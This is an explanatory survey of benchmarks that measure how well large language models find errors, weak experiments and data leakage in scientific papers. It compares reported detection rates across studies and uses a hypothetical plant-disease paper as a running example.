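The results from 2025 were much lower, partly because the models were weaker and partly because the tests were harder. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers from ten scientific fields with 91 real errors. The papers came from arXiv withdrawals and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and SPOT includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures, 18 were mismatched data, and only 2 concerned the set-up of an experiment.

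Each model received the whole paper, including its images, and had to list every error and its location. An answer counted only if the location was right and GPT-4.1 judged that the description matched the known error. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each found about 6%. The four open models each found less than 2%.

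These averages combine very different rates for different kinds of error. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a much weaker reviewer of mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. Answers also varied between attempts, so o3's overall rate rose to 37.8% when an error counted as found if any of four attempts caught it. The 6.1% precision is strict because Son and colleagues counted every criticism outside their list of 91 errors as false. They thought the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list.

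In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (August 2025), Dycke and Gurevych tested whether LLM reviewers notice faulty reasoning, a skill closer to the core of reviewing. They altered nearly 150 full papers so that the reasoning no longer held together, and compared the reviews that LLMs wrote before and after the change. A reviewer needed no outside knowledge to notice the fault. The researchers used a small language model to classify the text of the reviews, and measured how much the reviews shifted towards criticising the paper's soundness.

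The title gives their conclusion, but the measure is indirect. An LLM that already criticised the soundness of the original paper could name the new fault in the altered version without much change in emphasis. Xi and colleagues object that this approach cannot show whether an LLM located the faulty text.

*FLAWS*, from November 2025, tests whether LLMs can locate errors planted in a paper. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main claims from 623 ICML papers and wrote errors to invalidate them, 9,154 by GPT-5 and 4,025 by Gemini. Each model then removed errors that looked too easy and tried to find the rest in the altered source files. Xi and colleagues discarded every error found by the model that wrote it, which left 632 of GPT-5's errors and 1,560 of Gemini's. After compiling the papers and keeping one error per paper in each set, they had 713 altered papers.

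The reviewers in this test returned up to ten suspect passages in order of importance. The following rates are for finding the planted error:

| Model | Within three passages | Within ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's first choice was right in only 9.0% of cases. Much of its lead at ten passages came from returning more passages, typically nine compared with Gemini's four. Human checkers judged 110 of 118 sampled errors valid, so invalid planted errors explain little of the low scores.

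The filter explains more. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 looked for 1,358 errors it had planted and found 726 (53%). The task was easier because GPT-5 was reading source files and knew that somebody had broken a claim. But the 39.1% still covers only errors that GPT-5 had missed in that search, so a reviewer would probably find a larger share in an unfiltered sample.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) puts many errors into each paper instead of one. It uses 220 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS selected for talks in 2025, because such papers should contain few obvious errors of their own. Eight models wrote altered versions with 10 to 20 errors each, and more than ten errors per paper passed quality checks. The errors ranged from faulty method logic to exaggerated claims and missing ethical disclosures.

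On the 46 NeurIPS papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in one reading and about 62% when it reviewed each paper section by section with a shared summary of the whole. Without the summary, models were worse at finding errors that required comparing distant sections. Exaggerated claims were harder to detect than outright contradictions, and errors in abstracts were the hardest to find.

GPT-5 scored 39% on *FLAWS*, 51% or 62% on PaperAudit-Bench, and 43% or 64% on SPECS. The differences came from the errors, the instructions and the procedure around the model, and they are large enough that a single rate for GPT-5 as a reviewer means little.

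### Google's result on SPOT

In June 2026, Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool on part of SPOT, the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs. They reported that the tool found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the tool used in this test, found 16 (55.2%).

Comparing the single call with the tool is informative because both reviewed the same papers and were marked the same way. In one paper on the theory of Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of maps, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The tool's large computing budget was designed for this sort of check.

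The comparison with the 21.1% from 2025 is much less informative because that score covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already reached 62.6% with four attempts. Google also marked more leniently, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error, and one of the researchers then checked every decision. Jayaram and colleagues warn that their numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones.

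The result has two other limits. The test did not count false criticisms, although authors who used the tool at two conferences complained that it made false claims about their proofs. The errors were also public, because the authors had withdrawn or corrected the papers. The model may have seen a correction in training, and the tool's last step normally uses Google Search, which could find a withdrawal notice. Neither training nor search would reveal the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in new papers.

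### Sakana AI's planted contradictions

In October 2026, researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI published a larger test, *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five leading conferences. They first rewrote randomly chosen passages, but some of the changes contradicted the abstract and others only a minor implementation detail. To measure how much a statement mattered, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a graph of each paper linking its main claims to secondary claims, evidence, methods and details. They treated statements farther from the nearest main claim as less important. Each altered copy of a paper contained one contradiction at a chosen distance.

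Sakana AI's own system reads the main text three times, writing an outline, then detailed notes, then the review. Using Claude Sonnet 4 and four reviews per paper, it found more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims, about four times as many as the next best existing system. An error counted as found if any of the four reviews mentioned it. Even with a single review per paper, it averaged more than 20 points higher than the other systems across the whole test.

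Part of this lead came from the underlying model. The other systems used versions of OpenAI's GPT, and one of them improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4. The three readings added another large gain.

Every system generally detected contradictions less often the further they were from the main claims. This may be because LLM reviewers find important errors more often than unimportant ones, which would be encouraging. It may also be because authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an altered main claim conflicts with more of the paper, while a minor detail may appear only once elsewhere. The test cannot separate these two explanations.

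### Do planted errors predict performance on natural ones?

The Sakana AI study is unusual because it tested the same systems on both planted and natural errors. On the withdrawn papers collected by Zhang and Abernethy, Sakana AI's system found the error named in the withdrawal notice in only 16.1% of cases, and the other systems found it in between 2.4% and 9.0%. The rate for Sakana AI's system was 26.1% when the judge also accepted a similar complaint.

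The fall from over 70% is large, but the two sets differ in more than the origin of the errors. Most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and physics, while developers built these systems for machine-learning conferences. The withdrawal notices are also vague. One paper was withdrawn over a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review described the proof of Lemma 9 as unconvincing, but the judge did not count this as a match under the strict rule.

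A different model and prompt also gave much better results on withdrawn papers. In 2025, Zhang and Abernethy asked o3 for up to five critical problems, and it found 48.2% of the admitted errors. The file format mattered too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 11.0% when it read PDFs and 24.1% when it read the LaTeX source. So the difference between planted and natural errors can explain only part of the gap in the Sakana AI study.

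Planted errors are still likely to be easier to find than real ones, because they usually leave two passages in disagreement, whereas authors tend to carry their own mistakes through the whole paper. If the LeafSort team had counted correct answers wrongly, the same wrong accuracy would appear in the table, the abstract and the conclusion. Finding that kind of mistake requires knowing what the right result should look like.

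Planted text can also read oddly, so a reviewer could notice it without understanding the science. Human raters examined 50 of Sakana AI's contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

Some evidence suggests, however, that planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. *FLAWS* filters out the easiest errors, so the rest are harder to find than an average planted error and perhaps harder than many natural ones. The highest overall rate in any of these tests, 89.7% for Google's tool, is for natural errors. Those 29 errors were a favourable sample, though, because SPOT included only errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself.

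The PaperAudit-Bench detector scored high on one set of planted errors but not on another. Tu and colleagues trained this 14-billion-parameter model on errors planted in ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They tested it on errors planted in ICML papers, most of them written by two of the models that had also written the training errors. It found 57.1% of the errors in that test but 2.8% in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues. Much of the drop may come from the change in format, because the first test used single sections with about one error each, whereas the audit used whole papers, which the detector split into parts. The detector may also have learned to recognise patterns typical of the models that wrote its training errors.

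Rankings of reviewers seem to carry over from one test to another better than their detection rates do. Sakana AI's system led on both contradictions and withdrawn papers. Three models were tested on both sets of natural errors, SPOT and the withdrawn papers, and o3 ranked first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third on each. A conference could reasonably choose between two systems by planting errors in its own kind of paper, but it could not use the better system's detection rate to estimate how many of its authors' own mistakes that system would find.

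## Do they notice poor metrics, weak baselines and missing ablations?

Most of the planted errors described so far make a paper contradict itself. A badly designed experiment often creates no contradiction, because its numbers can all be correct and still not support the paper's claim. The November 2026 audit left out such experiments, so its high detection rates do not cover them.

A reviewer criticising an experiment may have to notice that something is missing, such as an ablation that the authors deleted or never ran; recognise that a choice is unsuitable, such as a dataset that does not fit the problem; or work out which further experiment could change the paper's conclusion. The results only partly support the expectation that these tasks get harder in that order.

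### Accuracy on a lopsided test set

Suppose that 950 of LeafSort's 1,000 test photographs showed healthy leaves, instead of 900, and that the results were as follows:

| Method | Diseased leaves found (of 50) | Healthy leaves wrongly flagged (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "healthy" | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Leaf-colour baseline | 45 | 55 | 94.0% |
| LeafSort | 10 | 0 | 96.0% |

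LeafSort labels 960 of 1,000 leaves correctly (950 healthy and 10 diseased), and the baseline labels 940 correctly (895 healthy and 45 diseased). If the paper reports only accuracy, LeafSort looks better, and the baseline looks worse than a program that labels every leaf healthy. But LeafSort misses 40 of the 50 diseased leaves, while the baseline misses 5.

Accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. The baseline makes 55 more false alarms than LeafSort but 35 fewer misses, so it is the better tool if a miss is more than about 1.6 times (55/35) as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, reverses the ranking, with 92.1% for the baseline and 60.0% for LeafSort.

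You can't tell from the accuracy alone how many of the 50 diseased leaves LeafSort found. A score of 96.0% means 40 mistakes, and any number of those could be diseased leaves it missed, so it might have found anywhere from 10 to 50.

The same weakness can come up in any of the three tasks. If the authors deleted an earlier draft's column for the number of diseased leaves found, the reviewer has to notice that the paper never reports that number. If the reviewer is judging the metric the authors kept, they have to see that accuracy can mislead when 95% of the leaves are healthy. To choose a decisive experiment, the reviewer has to see that counting the diseased leaves each method finds could reverse the ranking, while measuring accuracy on another 1,000 photographs with the same mix probably would not.

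### LimitGen's altered papers

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for each kind of weakness. Its benchmark, LimitGen, has one set of altered papers and one set of real submissions with human reviews.

For the altered set, they started from 1,408 language-processing papers posted to arXiv between March and May 2024 and kept 500 well-made experimental ones, so that the planted weakness would be the worst one in its area. Experts chose suitable edits for each paper, GPT-4o made them, and a human annotator checked the results. This gave 1,000 altered papers with eleven kinds of limitation.

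Three of the eleven kinds concern the literature review. Six others delete a metric, an analysis, the comparison with baselines, a dataset, an ablation, or the description of data cleaning. The remaining two replace a dataset or a method with an unsuitable one.

The models had an easier job than a conference reviewer. The prompt told them which area to criticise, such as experimental design, and they got credit if GPT-4o judged any of their top three critiques to be of the right kind. A model could therefore earn credit by asking for an ablation of the wrong part of the method. A second score, from 0 to 5, measured how closely the critique matched the planted weakness.

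Xu and colleagues tested four 2024 models, with and without retrieval. They also adapted MARG, an earlier system that divides the work among several copies of a model (here GPT-4o-mini). A "worker" is given the paper, an "expert" suggests what to look for, and a "leader" coordinates them. The table gives the percentage of altered papers in which each system raised the right kind of weakness.

| Weakness | Edit | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieval | MARG | MARG with retrieval |
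|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient metrics | Deletion | 50.4 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Limited analysis | Deletion | 46.4 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 90.9 |
| Insufficient baselines | Deletion | 27.0 | 41.7 | 66.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Limited datasets | Deletion | 64.5 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 38.5 | 69.2 |
| No ablation | Deletion | 4.8 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Low data quality | Deletion | 61.6 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 95.5 |
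| Unsuitable dataset | Replacement | 73.0 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 15.4 | 46.2 |
| Unsuitable method | Replacement | 56.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 82.4 | 78.9 |

"Insufficient metrics" means that the paper measures too little, and "limited analysis" means that it offers too little insight into how the model behaves and fails. The overview table in the published paper swaps these two definitions, but the examples in its appendix match the names.

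Some of these figures rest on very few papers. GPT-4o's rates for baselines, datasets and ablations fit a sample of 12 (16.7% is 2 of 12), so one paper can move them by about eight points. Its rates for the other kinds of weakness fit a sample of 25, and MARG's samples look about as small as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o-mini's rates fit the full set, which has about 60 papers for each kind of experimental-design weakness and 125 for each of the others.

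Two human experts reviewed 50 of the altered papers and raised the right kind of weakness in 86.0%, compared with 52.0% for GPT-4o and 77.9% for MARG with retrieval. These averages cover all eleven kinds of weakness, and Xu and colleagues did not break down the human score by kind, so it is unclear whether the experts also found missing ablations hardest.

### Why deletions can be hard to notice

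GPT-4o-mini caught 73.0% of the unsuitable datasets but only 27.0% of the deleted baselines and 4.8% of the deleted ablations.

The edits suggest a reason. In one paper on recognising emotions from text, sound and video, GPT-4o replaced a dataset of emotional conversations with IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. A model needs only general knowledge to see that this clashes with the rest of the paper. In a paper on generating artificial medical records, the edit deleted the comparison between the paper's new prompting strategy and a plain prompt, along with the research question that introduced it. The remaining text read smoothly, so to notice the gap a reviewer had to ask what evidence showed that the new strategy helped.

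Some deletions do leave traces in the remaining text. In the emotion paper, another edit removed the discussion of the baselines but kept the claim that the new method improved the score by 1.99%, without saying what the method was compared with.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found the same difficulty with newer models. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and tested two commercial reviewing tools and seven models, five of them in two reasoning settings each. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One removed a paper's statements that the authors had preregistered their plans and reported every measure. Without such statements, a reviewer should ask whether the authors tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked, but no system did.

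Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so he made it harder, partly by deleting text. His results come from only 10 papers in another field, and he checked only a sample of the errors by hand. Still, they suggest that models newer than those of 2024 have the same problem.

MARG's results show that a different procedure can help. GPT-4o-mini caught 4.8% of the missing ablations alone and 58.3% as part of MARG. MARG's instructions tell the leader to identify the paper's claims and then work with the expert to list the experiments, including ablations, that they would run to test those claims. They then compare this list with the experiments in the paper, so a missing ablation shows up as an item with no match.

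The same procedure did badly on unsuitable datasets, where MARG's rate was 15.4%. Only the top three critiques counted, so complaints about missing experiments may have pushed out complaints about the experiments in the paper.

### Detection or habit

A model can also score well on LimitGen by making the same complaints about every paper. Xu and colleagues report no results for the original, unedited papers, so their detection rates include any complaints the models would have made anyway. Requests for more datasets could easily be among them, and the three weaker models detected deleted datasets at least as often as GPT-4o did (64.5% to 70.5% of the time). Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 70.5% to 42.6% when it was given retrieved papers, which would be odd if it had been noticing the deletions.

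Complaints about baselines may be habitual too, since *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found them particularly common in LLM reviews. But the models working alone rarely mentioned ablations, so their low scores on ablations probably reflect a failure to look for them.

Retrieval helped GPT-4o most with experimental design. The program fetched related papers from the search service Semantic Scholar, and GPT-4o-mini extracted their methods and experiments for the reviewer. GPT-4o's detection rate for deleted baselines rose from 41.7% to 66.7%, perhaps because it could see what similar papers had compared against. GPT-4o-mini gained only 3.2 points from the same material.

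### Weaknesses that human reviewers reported

For the other half of LimitGen, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions and collected the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed. GPT-4o discarded weaknesses that were too short or made no substantive suggestion, then sorted the rest by area. A judge model compared the remaining weaknesses with each system's critiques.

GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers most on experimental design, where it raised 61.4% of their points and 34.1% of its own critiques matched one of theirs. The figures were 46.7% and 20.9% for methodology, and 45.1% and 14.8% for the analysis of results. Xu and colleagues suggest that agreement was highest on experimental design partly because human reviewers comment on it most, which gives a model more points to match.

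Many of the matches were vague. GPT-4o's critiques of experimental design averaged 0.70 out of 5 for closeness to the human critique, with unmatched critiques counted as 0. Matched critiques therefore averaged roughly 2, which on this scale means "only loosely related". For example, a model's request for "stronger baselines" can match a human critique that names two specific methods, though only the human critique gives the authors specific baselines to add.

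Human raters also scored a sample of the critiques from 1 to 5 without first seeing what the ICLR reviewers had written. With retrieval, GPT-4o's score for specific and practical criticism of experimental design rose from 3.41 to 4.55, but the share of the ICLR reviewers' points that it also raised increased by only 4.5 percentage points. Retrieval seems to have made the critiques more useful without making them much more like the reviewers' own.

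### Proposing the missing ablation

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) sets a harder test, in which a model reads a complete ICLR submission and has to name up to two specific ablations that the authors should have run. A later revision of the paper includes models from 2026.

Abramovich and Chechik built the answer key from real reviews. They collected about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 submissions to ICLR from 2023 to 2025 and kept those containing the letters "ablat". GPT-4o then picked out the reviews in which the reviewer requested a particular new ablation; a comment such as "lack of ablation study" was not enough. This left 5,960 papers, from which they sampled 50 for development and 300 for testing. On the development papers, GPT-4o counted the requested ablations correctly 88% of the time.

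Abramovich and Chechik checked whether the human reviewers' requests were worthwhile by looking at how authors responded. For 41 of the 50 development papers, the authors accepted the suggested ablations and added them in their reply or a later version. This is good evidence that the requests were reasonable, but weaker evidence that they mattered, because authors awaiting a decision have a strong incentive to do what reviewers ask, and an added ablation may leave the conclusion unchanged.

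| Model | Share of reviewers' ablations proposed | Share of proposals that matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 31% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 32% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 24% | 20% |

These figures are for a single call to each model. Giving GPT-5.4 tools for reading files and running commands did not help (35% and 29%). The gap between Llama 3.1 (2024) and GPT-5.4 is also small given how much models improved at finding planted errors in between.

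The scores may be low partly because a sensible proposal counts as wrong if no reviewer made it. One test paper improved an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data, using two changes. Llama suggested testing each change separately, which is what an ablation is for, but no reviewer had asked for it. Qwen proposed varying two minor settings. Abramovich and Chechik did not test humans on this task, and a second human reviewer might not have scored much above 37%.

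They did test humans on a companion task, in which the reader sees a paper only up to its method section and has to guess which ablations the authors ran. Ten doctoral students in machine learning each planned ablations for one paper and scored 0.66 on F1, which combines the detection rate and precision. GPT-5.4 scored 0.43, mainly because more of its proposals did not match the authors' ablations. The scoring counts only the authors' own ablations as correct, but this explains little of the gap. Of the 105 ablations GPT-5.4 proposed for the development papers, 58 matched the authors' own, only 7 others were valuable, and the remaining 40 were neither.

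In both tasks, the models often proposed changing settings instead of testing the paper's main idea. In the companion task, they were better at suggesting components to remove than at finding sensible replacements for them. They also tended to fill their quota of ablations even when a paper needed few, whereas a good reviewer sometimes has to conclude that nothing important is missing.

### Results with newer models

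No one appears to have published a rerun of LimitGen with models from 2026. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, 2026) covers a similar task but uses GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, both from 2024. The SPECS test by Biswas and colleagues combines all errors in evaluations into a single rate, so it does not show how well GPT-5 did on metrics or baselines alone.

The closest recent test asks models to design experiments rather than review them. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the research problem, related work and method from 300 machine-learning papers and asked for a full experimental plan for each. GPT-5.2 then scored six parts of each plan from 0 to 5 against the original paper's experiments.

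Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest total, 18.62 out of 30. It scored 3.99 for ablations and 4.62 for supplementary analyses, but 2.54 for metrics, 2.27 for baselines and 2.01 for datasets. No model reached 3 on any of the last three. This is almost the reverse of LimitGen, where models working alone did worst on ablations. The instructions in this test called for ablations, whereas LimitGen's prompt named only experimental design. A model may be able to plan an ablation but not notice that a paper lacks one. Choosing baselines and datasets depends more on knowing what researchers in a subfield currently use.

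Web search did not improve the models' plans overall. GPT-5.2's total score fell from 18.22 to 16.77, although its scores for datasets, baselines and metrics each rose slightly. The scores also depend on similarity to the published design, so a plan with different but equally good baselines could lose points.

### Which criticisms threaten the conclusion?

The request to count diseased leaves matters because the answer could overturn the claim that LeafSort is better. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether critiques matter in this way. They call a critique sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold.

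One dataset contains 23,215 critiques of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023, 62.4% written by human reviewers and the rest by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 listed each paper's main claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each critique was sound, which claim it challenged and how seriously. Only 27.1% of the critiques were both sound and substantive. Another 27.9% were sound but did not threaten a main claim, and 45.0% were unsound or uncertain.

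The proportions combine human and LLM critiques, so they do not show which group was better at finding the problems that matter. Ryu and colleagues also removed critiques that cited outside work, which would exclude a complaint that named a missing baseline and cited it.

The labels are uncertain too. Three experts judged whether 226 of the critiques were both sound and substantive, and their verdicts correlated with one another at only 0.60 on average. GPT-5.4 was about as consistent with the experts as they were with one another, with a correlation of 0.62, but experts often disagree about whether a flaw threatens a paper's conclusion.

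Ryu and colleagues then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, rewarding it for critiques that were sound and substantive and that covered the problems on the reference list. It outperformed much larger models on their test papers. GPT-5.4 was both the main grader and the source of the training labels, which could have favoured the trained model, but the training still helped when a different model did the grading.

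## Can they detect data leakage by reading the paper?

A careful reader could detect the data leakage in the LeafSort manuscript because it reports both that there were about five photographs of each plant and that the photographs were divided at random. Many real papers omit one of these facts, or the leak occurs in a step that appears only in the code. LLMs can diagnose leakage from a paper's text when the clues are there and the prompt asks about it. There is little evidence on whether they raise it without being asked or how often they suspect it in papers that have none.

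### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage broadly as a misleading link between a model's inputs and the right answers that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They sort it into eight kinds in three groups. The table applies each kind to LeafSort.

| Group | Kind | What it would look like in LeafSort |
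|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | The authors measure accuracy on the photographs they trained on |
| | Joint preprocessing | They adjust the brightness of each photograph using an average over all 10,000 |
| | Joint feature selection | They use all 10,000 photographs to choose which colour measurements the program receives |
| | Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets |
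| Features that give away the answer | Illegitimate feature | The program also receives a record of which plants the grower has treated for the disease |
| Test data that do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | The program learns from August photographs and predicts disease in July |
| | Non-independence | Photographs of the same plant are in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | The authors leave out leaves with faint early symptoms |

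The treatment record resembles a feature in a real case that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, in which a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Judging whether such a feature leaks the answer requires subject knowledge. If growers treat only plants that are already diagnosed, the record reveals the diagnosis, but if they treat every plant as a precaution, it does not.

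Whether non-independence is a problem also depends on the claim. Sharing plants between the two sets would be harmless if LeafSort only had to examine those same plants.

### How widespread it is

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews of published research in 17 scientific fields, which together found data leakage in 294 papers. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The share of affected papers ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research.

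The two researchers treat their total as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers, not the code. Their survey covers fields such as medicine that use machine learning to support scientific claims and excludes research on machine-learning methods, so the total is not a rate for machine-learning conferences.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) covers papers closer to the conference papers that LLM reviewers usually read. Fifteen researchers examined 72 papers on LLMs and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two readers for each paper. They judged leakage present in 15 papers, partly present in 5 and likely present in another 27.

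In a typical "likely" case, the test data had been online before the LLM under study finished training. Companies often do not disclose their models' training data, so nobody can tell from the paper whether the model had seen the test questions. The expert readers could therefore confirm at least some leakage in only 20 of the 47 papers where they suspected it. An LLM reading the same text would face the same limit.

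### The gesture-recognition paper

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) is the most direct test of whether LLMs can detect leakage in a real paper. The test uses a 2021 paper by Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi about a drone that recognises the gestures of people who need rescue. Six members of the researchers' laboratory performed ten gestures on camera. A program extracted the positions of 18 body joints from each video frame, and a neural network learned to identify the gesture from these positions. The researchers used 90% of the samples for training and 10% for testing. Accuracy was 99.47% on the training set and 99.09% on the test set.

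The strongest clue to leakage is how the researchers split the data. They pooled the samples and report only the percentage in each set, without saying whether they kept each person's samples together. If the six people contributed about equally, each supplied about 17% of the samples, so a 10% test set could not hold all of one person's samples. The same people were almost certainly in both the training and test sets, and the network could have learned their proportions and habits of movement. A rescue drone has to work on people it was not trained on, so the test does not support the claim.

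If the split was by frame, as Varga infers, the problem is worse, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical and many test samples would have had a near copy in the training set.

The results are weaker evidence of leakage. Accuracy on the two sets rose almost in step during training and ended only 0.38 percentage points apart. The confusion matrix, a table of which gestures the network mistook for which, has almost no mistakes. But ten distinct poses filmed in one laboratory might be easy to tell apart, which would produce the same pattern without any leakage.

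Rerunning the experiment could show how much the accuracy depends on having the same people in the training and test data. The researchers would train the network on five people, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until they had tested it on each person. Varga relies on the published paper and concludes that the results are consistent with leakage.

He then gave the PDF to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 with the same prompt. All six concluded that the procedure leaked or probably leaked, and named the overlap of people as a main cause. Five also pointed out the problem of neighbouring frames.

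### How much the six verdicts prove

The agreement shows that current models can recognise this kind of leakage in a full paper, but much less about how they would review the paper for a conference. Varga's prompt asked whether the procedure was "free from data leakage" and told the models to examine the evaluation protocol, the confusion matrix and the learning curves, which is where the clues are. Such prompts can change the results greatly, as they did for planted errors in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues.

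The test also had no leak-free paper, so a program that answered "leakage" to every paper would have matched all six models. Varga describes a suitable source of controls, HaGRID, a public collection of more than a million gesture images whose creators assign each person to only one of the training, validation and test sets. If the models had also reported leakage in a paper that used this split correctly, their answers on the drone paper would be little evidence that they can detect it.

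The verdicts may not be fully independent of human criticism either. Varga left existing critiques of the paper out of the prompts, but a model's training data could have included one.

The answers contain mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the researchers state they used a random split, but the sentence other models quote from the paper gives only the percentages. The sample counts DeepSeek-V3 copied from the paper add up to 9,869, but Kimi 2.5 gave a total of 8,869 and GLM-5 about 9,669. These mistakes don't change the diagnosis, but an author could use them to dismiss a valid criticism.

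Five of the six models also missed a second leak, which the paper describes explicitly. The researchers kept the version of the network with the highest test accuracy, so the test data helped choose the model it was supposed to evaluate. Only GLM-5 noticed, and it quoted the sentence describing the leak. The leak probably had little effect on the result, because accuracy had levelled off well before training ended. Still, finding it required no inference, and the prompt had asked about the evaluation protocol. The models may have recognised a familiar combination of few people, a percentage split and 99% accuracy without checking each step of the procedure.

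### Tests with more papers

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether models can judge experimental designs. It draws on papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR selected for talks or special notice from 2024 to 2026. An LLM pipeline described one experiment from each chosen paper in about 1,050 words, then made a second version with one planted flaw, usually changing about 2% of the text. Only 2.8% of the 1,858 pairs (about 52) involve leakage. The models had to choose the sounder design in each pair, and got full credit only if they chose correctly in both orders of presentation.

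Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of all pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The test excludes pairs that a panel of models found easy, so this rate is lower than it would be on an unfiltered set. However, human checkers judged only an estimated 86% of the pairs to have a real and consequential flaw.

A reviewer normally sees one design, with no sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the sound one the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse scoring designs separately than comparing the two directly.

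Ebadian and colleagues also gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hints on 896 harder pairs. Both models improved when told that one design was flawed, and naming the category of flaw produced the largest further gain. Varga's prompt named the category, so his six models had the easier task.

A model may also identify a leak without objecting to it. In one published example, a model identified that the image captions in the tampered design leaked some information about the answers. It called the leak minor and still preferred that design, because the description disclosed the leak rather than leaving the procedure unspecified.

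In *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, a Princeton senior thesis advised by Narayanan, Jerdee (2025) used LLMs to answer questions about papers' abstracts and full texts, narrowing 5 million papers down to 1,000. According to the thesis abstract, the search doubled the number of papers known to be affected by leakage and pointed to thousands more.

The title suggests that the program looked for reviews in which other researchers had already reported leakage. That is much easier than diagnosing leakage, because the text discusses the problem openly, although the wording differs between fields. Princeton restricts access to the full thesis, and the public abstract does not name the model or give error rates. The thesis is therefore good evidence that LLMs can help survey the problem, but it does not show that they can find unreported leakage.

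### Leaks that appear only in the code or data

A reader can detect a leak when the paper describes the step that caused it. The reader can notice that there is no test set, that the features include a treatment for the disease being predicted, that the training period runs later than the test period, or that the authors excluded borderline cases. Leakage from preprocessing the training and test data together is harder to see, because "We filled in missing values" is accurate whether the authors calculated the replacements from the training data alone or from all the data.

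Kapoor and Narayanan found leaks of this sort in research on predicting civil wars. They checked 12 papers with public code and data and found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome.

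After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They write on the Princeton site that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

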